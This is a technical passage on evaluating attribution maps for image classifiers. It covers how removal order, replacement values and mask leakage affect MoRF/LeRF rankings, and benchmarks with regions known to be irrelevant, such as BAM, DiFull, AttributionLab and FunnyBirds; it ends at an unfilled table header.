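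Papers should show the whole removal curve, from 0 to 100% of pixels, and not just its area, so that readers can look up the point that matches their use. Someone who plans to discard the lowest-scoring 30% of pixels needs the output at 30%, and a map with a better average over the whole range can still do worse there.

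## Replacement values and the disagreement between removal orders

Srinivas and Fleuret reversed the usual order of removal because artefacts, such as artificial edges, can improve a map's result in MoRF but should only worsen it in LeRF. In their argument, the change in a network's output is the sum $L + E$, where $L$ comes from the missing content and $E$ from the artefacts.

However, the two parts could offset each other, because an artefact can raise the class score while the loss of an important pixel lowers it. A bigger problem is that the argument concerns one map at a time, while the test is mostly used to compare maps. The comparison is fair only if $E$ is about the same for every map.

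Grainy and smooth maps do not meet this condition. In the earlier comparison, a hundred scattered pixels had 400 exposed sides and a 10 by 10 square had 40. If each side lowers the output by 0.0005, removing the scattered pixels lowers it by 0.2 and removing the square lowers it by 0.02, before counting the loss of their content. In LeRF, a smooth map could discard important pixels that contribute 0.18 to the output and still score the same as a grainy map that discarded none. In MoRF, the same difference favours the grainy map. Switching from MoRF to LeRF therefore shifts the advantage from grainy maps to smooth ones, such as GradCAM's, but does not remove it.

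### How much of the curve comes from the replacement value

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, by Rong, Leemann and colleagues, includes figures that allow a rough check. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 84.5% and removed pixels in both orders. They replaced the pixels either with the dataset's mean colour or with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the edges much less visible. The table gives the original network's accuracy, in per cent, for two of their eight attribution methods.

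| Pixels removed | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad: mean colour | Blend | Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad: mean colour | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 74.3 | 82.2 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| Lowest 50% | 57.6 | 81.0 | 46.9 | 59.7 |
| Highest 10% | 44.1 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Highest 50% | 14.7 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 64.8 |

For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, removing the lowest-scoring half of the pixels lowers accuracy by 27 points with the mean colour but only 3.5 with the blend. Removing the highest-scoring half lowers it by 70 points with the mean colour and 39 with the blend. The choice of replacement value accounts for 23 points in LeRF and 31 in MoRF. The effect is smaller in LeRF when measured in points, as Srinivas and Fleuret supposed, but much larger as a share of the total loss, at 87% compared with 44%. If the low-scoring pixels really matter little, removing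 them causes little genuine loss, and a poor replacement value can easily hide it.

These shares probably overstate the artefacts. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so a blend also restores much of the removed information.

With both replacement values, removing the second map's lowest-scoring pixels hurts the network's performance more than removing its highest-scoring ones, at both 10% and 50% removal. The pixels this map scores low are therefore not safe to ignore. One possible cause is that the map ranks pixels by signed score, which would put evidence against the class at the bottom.

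### Rankings that change with the replacement value

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the choice of replacement value affects which attribution method ranks best. The study tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 validation images. Its 11 replacement schemes included random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages, shuffled pixels and changes to the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking by deletion, which is MoRF summarised by the area under the output curve, varied greatly between schemes. Rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

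Removal orders also disagree in a linear model, where we can trace the cause. The function $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ outputs 7 at the point (4, 1). Replacing $x_1$ with 0 changes the output by 4 and replacing $x_2$ with 0 changes it by 3, so $x_2$ is the less important input. If removal instead means adding random noise between 0 and 1, the average changes are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ is less important. Input×Gradient gives the right order for replacement with 0, with scores of 4 and 3, while the plain gradient gives the right order for added noise, with scores of 1 and 3.

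Picard and colleagues state this as a theorem for all linear models. With zero as the replacement value, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method that averages the network's outputs over random masks, all achieve the best possible deletion score. They say that with added uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad achieve it instead. The second half of the proof contains a sign error. The noise is positive on average, so adding it to the input with the largest positive weight raises the output, whereas a good deletion score requires the output to fall. With positive weights, the gradient order is optimal only if the test measures the size of the change, as the LeRF formula $D(k)$ does. The main conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ when the replacement is zero and on $w_i$ alone when noise is added.

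Both answers in the two-input example are correct. One kind of removal measures what the input's current value contributes compared with zero, and the other measures the effect of increasing that value a little. A claim that a pixel is unimportant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement value.

Insertion looked more robust in these experiments, because the ranking of methods changed much less between replacement schemes. That would also support LeRF, since the two tests are equivalent over the full range. But Picard and colleagues also measured how far the altered images were from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. They suspect that insertion favours maps that bring the image back near the training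 data in the fewest steps. This criticism applies mainly to the late part of a LeRF curve, where little of the image remains, and less to a test that removes only the lowest-scored 20% of pixels and so leaves most of the image intact.

LeRF rankings are not always stable either. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rong and colleagues, the rank correlation between LeRF with the mean colour and with the blend was only 0.10 for the original network, compared with 0.43 for MoRF. These tests compared fewer methods on smaller images and recorded accuracy at set levels of removal, so they do not directly contradict the ImageNet result. But they show that LeRF rankings obtained with different replacement values may be almost unrelated.

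### The search for a neutral value

A good replacement value should remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues, who measured removal by how far the network's logits shrink, found that the existing schemes that removed the most information also produced the images least like the training data. In most cases, the network confidently predicted a class even for an image made up only of replacement values.

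Filling a gap with realistic content causes a different problem, because it can restore the feature that the test removed. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, a generative model will probably paint it back, so the output hardly changes even though the network relies on the snow. This is a serious weakness for LeRF, because a map that wrongly gives the snow a low score would pass. Filling the gap with a blend of neighbouring pixels has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

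Their own proposal is to search for an image that produces zero activation in the layer before the output, so that the final scores depend only on that layer's constants. The resulting image differs a lot from one network to another, and it balances removal and familiarity better than the other schemes. They acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution. The zero activation also applies only to the complete image, so a piece of it next to a piece of a photograph may not be neutral.

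With transformers, one can sometimes avoid choosing a replacement value by dropping a patch from the sequence instead of painting over it. Picard and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues in which removal is slightly better defined for vision transformers, because the network already treats patches as separate units, called tokens. Picard and colleagues still painted over pixels in their own tests on a transformer, so the instability they found is not evidence against dropping patches.

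Language models also take tokens as input, in this case words or parts of words, so both removal orders apply directly, as in DeYoung and colleagues' tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Deleting a word needs no replacement value, but it moves the later words forward and can change what the others mean. Suppose a map gives "not" a low score in "The film was not good". Deleting it leaves a natural sentence with the opposite meaning, and a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative should change its answer, so LeRF would expose the error without an unusual input. Other deletions leave ungrammatical fragments, and a placeholder used in place of a word may have been rare in the model's training data. As with images, the output can then change because the input is unusual as well as because the word is missing.

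### What the shape of the removed area reveals

Retraining lets the network adapt to the replacement value, but Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Rong and colleagues examined how much these positions reveal about the class.

Their analysis uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks which pixels the test removed, and $x'$ the image after replacement. The uncertainty about the class, its entropy, is $H(C)$. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the altered image is $H(C \mid x')$. The mutual information is the difference:

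$$I(x';C) = H(C) - H(C \mid x')$$

It limits how accurate any classifier of the altered images can be. With two equally common classes and 0.5 bits of information, for example, the best possible accuracy lies between 75% and 89%. A test with retraining therefore measures $I(x';C)$ indirectly. Rong and colleagues split it into three terms:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The first term is the information about the class that the altered image adds once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the mask can be fully recovered from the altered image, the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

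Suppose an object appears on the left in one class and on the right in the other, and the two classes are equally likely. An attribution map correctly scores the object high, and MoRF replaces it with a grey patch. The remaining background contains no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The position of the patch determines the class, so the second term is 1 bit. The patch is visible, so the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, and a retrained network can reach 100% accuracy without seeing the object. If the replacement hid the patch perfectly, the third term would also be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

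This leak pushes the MoRF and LeRF results in opposite directions. In MoRF, it makes a good map look bad because accuracy stays high when it should fall. In LeRF, high accuracy counts in the map's favour. Rong and colleagues describe a map whose lowest-scoring pixels lie at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. Such a map could get a perfect LeRF result with retraining while providing no sensible information about the network.

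To find out how much a real mask reveals, they trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for full images. They also trained a second, small network to identify which pixels the test had replaced. When the replacement value was the mean colour, this network made almost no errors, so the third term could not offset the leak.

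As expected, the two removal orders disagreed most about the SmoothGrad variant, whose map has a shape that reveals much about the class. When the test used the mean colour and retraining, this variant ranked first in LeRF and last in MoRF among Integrated Gradients and its three averaged variants.

### Hiding the mask

Rong and colleagues designed Noisy Linear Imputation, the blend used in the first table, to make the mask hard to see. It models every missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$.

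When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their values are unknowns in the same equation. The procedure therefore writes one equation for each missing pixel and solves them together. Each equation involves only a few pixels, so this is fast even for large gaps. The procedure then adds a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network cannot recognise replaced pixels by their exact fit with their neighbours.

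With this replacement, all four methods ranked the same in both removal orders, with the SmoothGrad variant first. The retrained accuracies suggest that the change came mainly from MoRF, where information leaking from the mask had hidden a drop in accuracy. When the highest-scoring half of the pixels was removed, accuracy for the SmoothGrad variant was 75.0% with the mean colour and 67.5% with the blend. When the lowest-scoring half was removed, it was 81.3% with both.

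Across all eight methods, the blend raised the rank correlation between the two orders from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. It also raised the correlation between the original and retrained networks' rankings from 0.15 to 0.84 in MoRF and from 0.09 to 0.94 in LeRF. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary and named the test without it Remove and Debias (ROAD). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

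### The disagreement that leakage cannot explain

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause much of the inconsistency between removal orders. That is plausible for retrained networks, which see thousands of masks with their labels. But the disagreement was just as large without retraining, when the network had never trained on masked images and so couldn't have learned to associate masks with labels. A silhouette in the mean colour might still resemble an object the original network knows, but this would leak much less information.

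In a more informative comparison in the paper's appendices, Rong and colleagues repeated the tests on Food-101, a collection of food photographs, and also filled the gaps with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic content. The table shows the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF.

| Dataset and network | Mean colour | Noisy blend | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
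| CIFAR-10, original | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, original | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

With retraining, both ways of hiding the mask improved agreement on both datasets, which fits the leakage explanation well. For the original networks, agreement improved in only one of four cases. On Food-101, the blend reduced agreement from 0.32 to −0.03, and the GAN produced clear disagreement.

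The GAN results are hard to explain by leakage, because on CIFAR-10 the GAN's fillings hid the mask best, or by artefacts alone, because those fillings also looked the most natural. However, the GAN invents content. In one example it gave a dog new markings, and at high levels of removal it produced artefacts. Rong and colleagues also warn that the Food-101 curves lie close together, so small differences can change the ranking. Still, the rise to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 was measured with one network and one replacement value, and it did not recur on the larger images.

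They acknowledge that the rankings may also differ because the removal orders measure different abilities. A method "might be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels", so perfect agreement may be undesirable. If so, a better replacement value would make each test more accurate without making the rankings the same.

### Information shared between high- and low-scoring pixels

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) argues that some disagreement between removal orders is unavoidable because high- and low-scoring pixels often contain the same information. The paper compares two maps of a ship. The first spreads its high scores over the whole picture, so removing either the high- or the low-scoring pixels still leaves a bit of everything visible. The second gives high scores to the entire ship. Removing its high-scoring pixels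 takes away the ship's outline, and removing its low-scoring pixels takes away the whole sky. The first map does better when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first (LeRF), and the second does better when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first (MoRF).

A smaller example isolates this effect from artefacts and leakage. Suppose a network that recognises dogs outputs 1 if the image contains at least one ear and at least one eye, and 0 otherwise. Map C ranks the left ear first, then the left eye, the right ear and the right eye. Map D ranks both ears above both eyes. The table shows the output after each of the four removals.

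| Map | MoRF | LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| C: left ear, left eye, right ear, right eye | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| D: left ear, right ear, left eye, right eye | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Map D scores best in MoRF because removing its top two parts leaves no ears, while Map C scores best in LeRF because its top two parts are enough to recognise the dog. No replacement value could make the two orders agree here.

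This complicates the objection about smooth maps. Scattered removal creates more edges, which hurts grainy maps in LeRF, but it also leaves a neighbour with similar content beside nearly every missing pixel, which helps them. With a black or grey replacement value, either effect could be larger. With a blend, the edges mostly disappear but the neighbours still help, so a grainy map may gain in LeRF for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

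Qin and colleagues provide some evidence of how much information high- and low-ranked pixels can share. They divided MNIST digits into 49 small squares and chose the 24 most important with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of an image. One generative model then reconstructed the full digit from those 24 squares, and a second did the same from the other 25. The gaps were filled with pixel values drawn at random from the training images, to make it harder to tell which squares were missing. The original classifier, which was 93% accurate, reached 83.2% on the first set of reconstructions and 76.5% on the second, so the lower-ranked squares still contained most of the information needed to identify the digit. The 76.5% may be somewhat too high, because the generative models were trained on the classifier's predictions as well as on the images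 and could have learned to draw a recognisable digit from clues that the classifier would not use.

They recommend reporting two accuracies for a fixed selection, one with the selected parts and one with the rest. One method beats another only if it is at least as good on both, with a selection that is no larger. Otherwise the two methods are incomparable. This keeps the two claims about a map separate, but often there is no winner.

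### Disagreement across networks and datasets

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020) compared several tests that use the original network without retraining, and found what Rong and colleagues called "alarmingly low agreement" between the tests.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, examined the question on a larger scale in 2024. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, evaluates eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset, using both removal orders. For nine of the combinations, they calculated the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF. They counted correlations above 0.8 as strong and those between 0.6 and 0.8 as moderate, and none of the nine was strong.

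Changing the network or dataset also changed the ranking. Within a single order, rankings correlated strongly in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between datasets. A method's success in LeRF on one network is therefore weak evidence that its low scores are reliable on another. The rankings varied little between stages of training of the same network. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite scenes, they were nearly the same after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data, so the disagreement between orders is unlikely to be random variation from training.

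Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD's replacement value on two of the combinations, in both orders. Again no correlation was strong, and they concluded that ROAD does no better than ordinary removal on more varied networks and datasets. This conclusion is based on only four rankings. It also conflicts less with the original paper than it might seem, because a correlation of 0.61 would count as barely moderate on Duan and colleagues' scale.

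### Scores that combine both orders

Many researchers merge the two rankings when they conflict. Blücher and colleagues proposed the Symmetric Relevance Gain in 2024 to make results depend less on the replacement value. It subtracts the area under the MoRF curve from the area under the LeRF or insertion curve, as does the summary score that Trędowicz and colleagues use for READ.

The subtraction is useful because both removal orders create the same number of artificial edges over the full range, however grainy the map is. Removing the top $k$ of $n$ pixels creates the same boundary between removed and remaining pixels as removing the bottom $n - k$. If each edge lowers the output by a fixed amount, the subtraction cancels the effect completely. In practice it cannot cancel exactly, because an output that is already near zero in MoRF can fall little further.

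Picard and colleagues tested the combined score with 10 replacement schemes and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking still changed from scheme to scheme. They suspect the ranking looked more stable in the original study because the replacement values there removed relatively little information.

Meta-Rank goes further and merges all 26 tests into one score per method. It counts how often each method beats each of the others, converts the win rates into log odds and fits a single number to each method. Input×Gradient came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07, while Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, came last with −3.97. If one method beat another in every LeRF test and lost to it in every MoRF test, its win rate would be 50%, the same as if the two were equally good at both. If these tests removed pixels by setting them to zero, the top two methods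 may have ranked highest partly because they multiply by the input, which matches that replacement value.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, go a step further and train a network to produce maps that do well in both tests. Their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{del}} \cdot \text{deletion} - \lambda_{\text{ins}} \cdot \text{insertion}$$

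with both weights set to 1. Sorting pixels by score is a problem for training, because a tiny change in a score either leaves the order as it was or makes it jump. AHA therefore uses a soft version of sorting, in which a region can belong partly to several ranks. It ranks the squares of a grid instead of single pixels, and varies the size and position of the grid so that the maps do not exploit one particular division of the image. An optional refinement trains the network for a few more steps on the very image that needs explaining.

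Schinagl and colleagues report results for each removal order as well as the difference between them, so readers can see what the difference alone leaves out. The table shows results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, on the ImageNet validation set, with maps for the predicted class. Each figure is the area under the accuracy curve, averaged over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. TIS scores patches by dropping groups of them from the transformer's input. MDA searches for the best order of patches for each image.

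| Method | MoRF (lower is better) | LeRF (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.214 | 0.718 | 0.504 |
| MDA | 0.251 | 0.704 | 0.453 |
| AHA | 0.191 | 0.670 | 0.480 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.160 | 0.722 | 0.562 |

Without refinement, AHA beats MDA on the combined score, but MDA does clearly better in LeRF. Someone who wanted to discard low-scoring regions and chose by the combined score would therefore pick AHA, the worse method for that purpose. AHA beats MDA on the combined score only because of the regions its maps score high. Leaving aside the refined version, AHA ranks first of nine methods in MoRF, fourth in LeRF and second on the combined score.

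Refined AHA leads in both columns, beating TIS by 0.054 in MoRF but by only 0.004 in LeRF. When Schinagl and colleagues measured the probability of the predicted class instead of accuracy, TIS was slightly ahead on insertion (0.609 to 0.608), although refined AHA had a much better combined score. The refinement optimises nearly the same quantities that the test measures. The researchers say that additional tests with MAS, ROAD and hand-drawn object outlines confirm AHA's advantage, and they acknowledge that insertion and deletion are only proxies for explanation quality and depend on the replacement value.

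Maps C and D both get a combined score of exactly 0, because for each map the network's output at every step is the same in both removal orders. Taking the difference therefore hides the fact that the network can recognise the dog from the top half of Map C but not from the top half of Map D.

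## Tests with regions known to be irrelevant

In a removal test, researchers replace pixels and use the change in the output to infer which ones mattered, so the result can depend on the replacement value. They can instead design the data or the network so that certain pixels are known not to matter, then check how high the map scores them. High scores on those pixels are false positives, so this method directly tests specificity.

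If $R$ is the irrelevant region and $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, a common measure is the region's share of the total score:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

The measure is 0 for a perfect map and equals the region's share of the image area for a map that scores every pixel the same. It weights each error by its size, as Li and colleagues' soundness does, so it can differ a lot from specificity. If one pixel in an irrelevant region of 1,000 pixels holds 30% of the total score and the other 999 score 0, the measure is 0.30 but the specificity within the region is 0.999.

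The result is only as reliable as the reason for calling the region irrelevant. Researchers may assume irrelevance from the training labels, or build it into the data or the network.

### Irrelevance assumed from the labels

An outline of the labelled object gives the weakest guarantee that the pixels outside it are irrelevant. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares baselines for methods such as Integrated Gradients on medical images. It reports a "false positive attribution rate", the fraction of the total score that falls outside a segmentation mask.

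A network can easily use something outside the mask. Zhou and colleagues describe a cancer centre that stamps the time in the top left corner of its X-ray images. A larger share of its patients have cancer than at a general hospital, so a network trained on images from both may learn to use the timestamp. A correct map would then highlight the timestamp, and the false positive attribution rate would count this as an error. The 2025 paper also calls overlap with the mask a measure of plausibility, which better describes what these masks can test.

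### Irrelevance built into the data

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels and trained a convolutional network on the result. Test accuracy hardly changed, yet the network's gradient maps were consistently non-zero on the patch across the test images. They looked only at the inner 8 by 8 pixels to exclude effects of the neighbouring picture content.

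Kim and colleagues propose that this happens because networks do not filter out irrelevant features, so anything that produces a positive value passes through the ReLU whether or not it helps with the classification. Irrelevant pixels could then meet the condition for a non-zero gradient in a ReLU network, which is that every layer has at least one active unit that the pixel feeds into.

To support this, Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images and switched off the network's internal activations either at the object's position or in the background. Switching off the object's activations reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class more than switching off the background's did. Yet the network's filters seemed to respond to the background about as readily as to the object, although the researchers judged this only by eye. They also found that small gradients on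 irrelevant features grow through repeated multiplication as they pass back to the pixels.

They caution that the experiment does not show that all noise in a gradient map falls on irrelevant features. A high score for the patch can also be accurate, because the network's output may depend on the patch even though the patch is irrelevant to the label. When they compared attribution methods, they used the same patch for every image. Such a patch cannot help to tell the classes apart, but training does not teach the network to ignore it either. In a linear model with the output $wx + vp + b$, where the patch value $p$ is always 0.8 in training, the term $vp$ is a constant like $b$, so $v$ could end up at 2. The gradient for the patch would then be 2, and replacing $p$ with 0 would lower the output by 1.6.

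Later image benchmarks often rely on the same kind of guarantee. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so the paper describes it as reasonable to assume that the network uses only the shape. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides hand-built models for its tabular tests but not for its images. For the images, it treats the shape and a 3-pixel contour around it as relevant, and everything else as irrelevant. It includes the contour because detecting an edge requires pixels on both sides. Users can change the contour's width, so the boundary of the irrelevant region is partly a matter of judgement even in artificial images.

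### Objects that matter less

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, make a weaker claim that is easier to check. Their benchmark, BAM, requires only that a region be less important to one network than to another, or less important than the pixels it covers, rather than completely unimportant. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 10 kinds of object appears in 1,000 images of each of the 10 kinds of scene, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

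The networks' accuracies confirmed that they relied on different parts of the image. The scene network was 94.0% accurate on the combined images, 95.5% without the objects and 9.8%, about chance, with only the objects on a grey background. The object network was 93.1% accurate with only the objects and 9.7% with only the scenes. However, the objects were not entirely irrelevant to the scene network, because its confidence was higher without the object in most of the images it classified correctly.

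BAM's first measure is the average score of the object's pixels in the object network's map minus their average score in the scene network's map. Using the difference prevents a map that is zero everywhere from ranking best. GradCAM had the largest difference of the methods that score pixels.

The second measure uses only the scene network. It counts how often a region scores lower with an object pasted into it than without the object. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best, while randomly chosen regions gave about 50%. Yang and Kim call the share of remaining cases the false positive rate, but it differs from the rate in the four-cell table. A map passes if the region's average score is 0.60 with a dog and 0.70 without it, even though the dog looks bright, and fails if the averages are 0.02 and 0.01, even though the region is dark in both cases.

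For the third measure, they adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to an image left the outputs for all classes nearly unchanged. The average score of the region where the dog was added should then change by less than 10%. For most methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient, it rose by much more in over 80% of the images. These increases are good evidence that the maps are misleading if the network ignores each pixel of the dog. The adjustment doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes the dog's total effect small, and its parts may still have effects that cancel.

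Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, with the dog appearing in one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests were always among the classes with the dog. When the dog was in one to six classes, removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When it was in seven or more, removing it changed the accuracy by at most 2 points. GradCAM's scores for the dog followed this change closely. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed, and the dog's edges remained visible in all of them.

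### Forcing the network to use a planted mark

Zhou and colleagues object that designs like BAM do not control which features a network learns. If the scene determines the label, a network can rely on the scene alone, even when an object also predicts the label. They checked another benchmark, in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on it could be accurate with only the foreground or only the background, so a high score for the foreground was not necessarily wrong.

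To remedy this, they randomised the labels. They took pairs of similar bird species, gave each photograph one of two labels at random, and then altered part of the image in only one of the classes by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network with high accuracy had to use the alteration.

A network can also use the absence of a mark as evidence. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has one at the bottom. A network can classify every image using only the top edge, which has no mark in the second class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a mark could appear as relevant, and expect nearly all of the score to fall there.

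Of 100 ResNet-34 networks trained for the test, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and five attribution methods were tested on those 70. None consistently gave the relevant region nearly all of the score. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69% of the score to a relevant region that covered 40% of the image. The other 31% fell on the remaining 60%, so a pixel that was supposed to be irrelevant received, on average, about 30% as much score as a relevant one.

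The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when the network used its absence as evidence. They also did not reliably reveal faint alterations. A viewer could therefore overlook an artefact that the network depends on, because it scores low on the map.

High accuracy proves that the network uses the altered region, but not that it ignores the rest. Suppose the mark changes a network's output by 10 and the bird changes it by at most 1. The mark then decides every prediction, yet the map explains an output that also depends on the bird. If the alteration is a change in brightness, the network may also need the surroundings to judge whether the region is unusually bright, and the surroundings would then act as a suppressor. Zhou and colleagues accept that other features may distract their networks, but they consider the effect small because the error rate is at most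 5%. A low error rate limits the effect on the predicted class, but the output score could still depend on those features.

Clark and colleagues found that watermarks received high scores whether or not they had been informative in training. They warn that if a planted mark is relevant and also stands out visually, a method that only highlights conspicuous things will do well, and they call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background. Such a method does worse on BAM's scene network, where the conspicuous object is the less important part of the image.

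### Irrelevance built into the network

Cutting a region's connections to the output ensures that the region has no influence on it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, did this with grids of four ImageNet pictures. In an ordinary grid test, a map for the class in one cell should put its positive scores in that cell. But the network processes all four pictures, and a dog in another cell can contribute to the score for that class even if it is a different breed. A high attribution score on that dog may then be correct.

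In their stricter setting, DiFull, each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three cells cannot affect that head's output. Rao and colleagues also put a second picture of the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class.

GradCAM failed this test at its usual layer because it averages the gradient over all positions of a feature grid. Suppose a grid that responds to dogs has the value 5 in the top left and bottom right cells. The gradient is 0.8 in the top left and 0 in the other three cells, so the average is 0.2. GradCAM scores both dogs at $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, although only the top left one can affect the output. LayerCAM, a variant that does not average the gradient, avoided the error. RISE also did poorly, because its random masks often cover pixels in several cells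 at once, and it credits those pixels together.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and Guided Backpropagation were all nearly perfect. But these methods can hardly fail, because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is exactly 0. Their success is therefore weak evidence about how they score pixels that are connected to the output but make no difference to it. On ordinary grids, their maps of the input pixels put positive scores outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot be used to evaluate the scores within the connected cell either.

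Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set all of a network's weights by hand. They argue that designing the data alone is not enough, and give the example of a network trained on two images, one per class, each with a large object in the centre and a small one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it got one of the two wrong, which is chance level. It had learned to ignore the central objects, so a benchmark that counted them as relevant would have treated a correct low score as a false negative. Two training images are an extreme case, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

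Their hand-built network identifies the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. It first checks whether each pixel has a particular colour $(R, G, B)$:

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Here $I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r = R$ and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms work the same way. If all three values match, the result is $3 - 2 = 1$, and if only two match, it is 0. The following layers count the matching pixels, and each class's score is the count for its colour. Every patch pixel therefore matters equally, and the background does not matter.

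Zhang and colleagues compared maps with this known answer using precision and recall (sensitivity), both weighted by the attribution scores. A method passed if the harmonic mean of the two was at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey (RGB 20, 20, 20). The improvement was mainly in precision, and it is partly automatic because every background pixel then equals the baseline and so scores 0. Nobody knows which baseline colour would have this effect in a photograph.

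Even in AttributionLab, whether a background pixel is irrelevant depends on what replaces it. Painting it in one of the counted colours would change the count, whereas nothing painted into a disconnected DiFull cell could change the output. DiFull therefore gives a stronger guarantee of irrelevance, but AttributionLab also tests the scores of pixels that the network processes. Its network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained one.

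### Measuring irrelevance by removing parts

Another way to answer the objection that networks may use supposedly useless regions is to test whether they do. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The same bird can be rendered again without its beak, so removal leaves neither a grey hole nor an artificial edge. Half of the training images also had randomly chosen parts missing, so such birds were not unusual inputs for the network.

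Distractibility is the share of unimportant parts and background objects that the map does not flag as important, averaged over images. A part or object counts as unimportant if removing it alone lowers the class score by less than 5%. Apart from the averaging, this is specificity computed over parts and objects instead of pixels.

The test treats a part as unimportant if removing it alone has no effect, within a tolerance. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, both can count as unimportant, as the inputs in the OR case did, and a map that highlights them loses points. A part whose removal raises the score also counts as unimportant, even though the network uses it as evidence against the class. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise defines the correct scores by interventions on the input, so those scores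 also depend on the choice of intervention.

### Agreement with removal tests

FunnyBirds also includes a removal test, which deletes all the parts that a map does not flag and records how often the predicted class stays the same. This resembles a single point on a LeRF curve, but without the usual problem of unfamiliar images. The table gives specificity first and the share of unchanged predictions second, for six methods on three networks.

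| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
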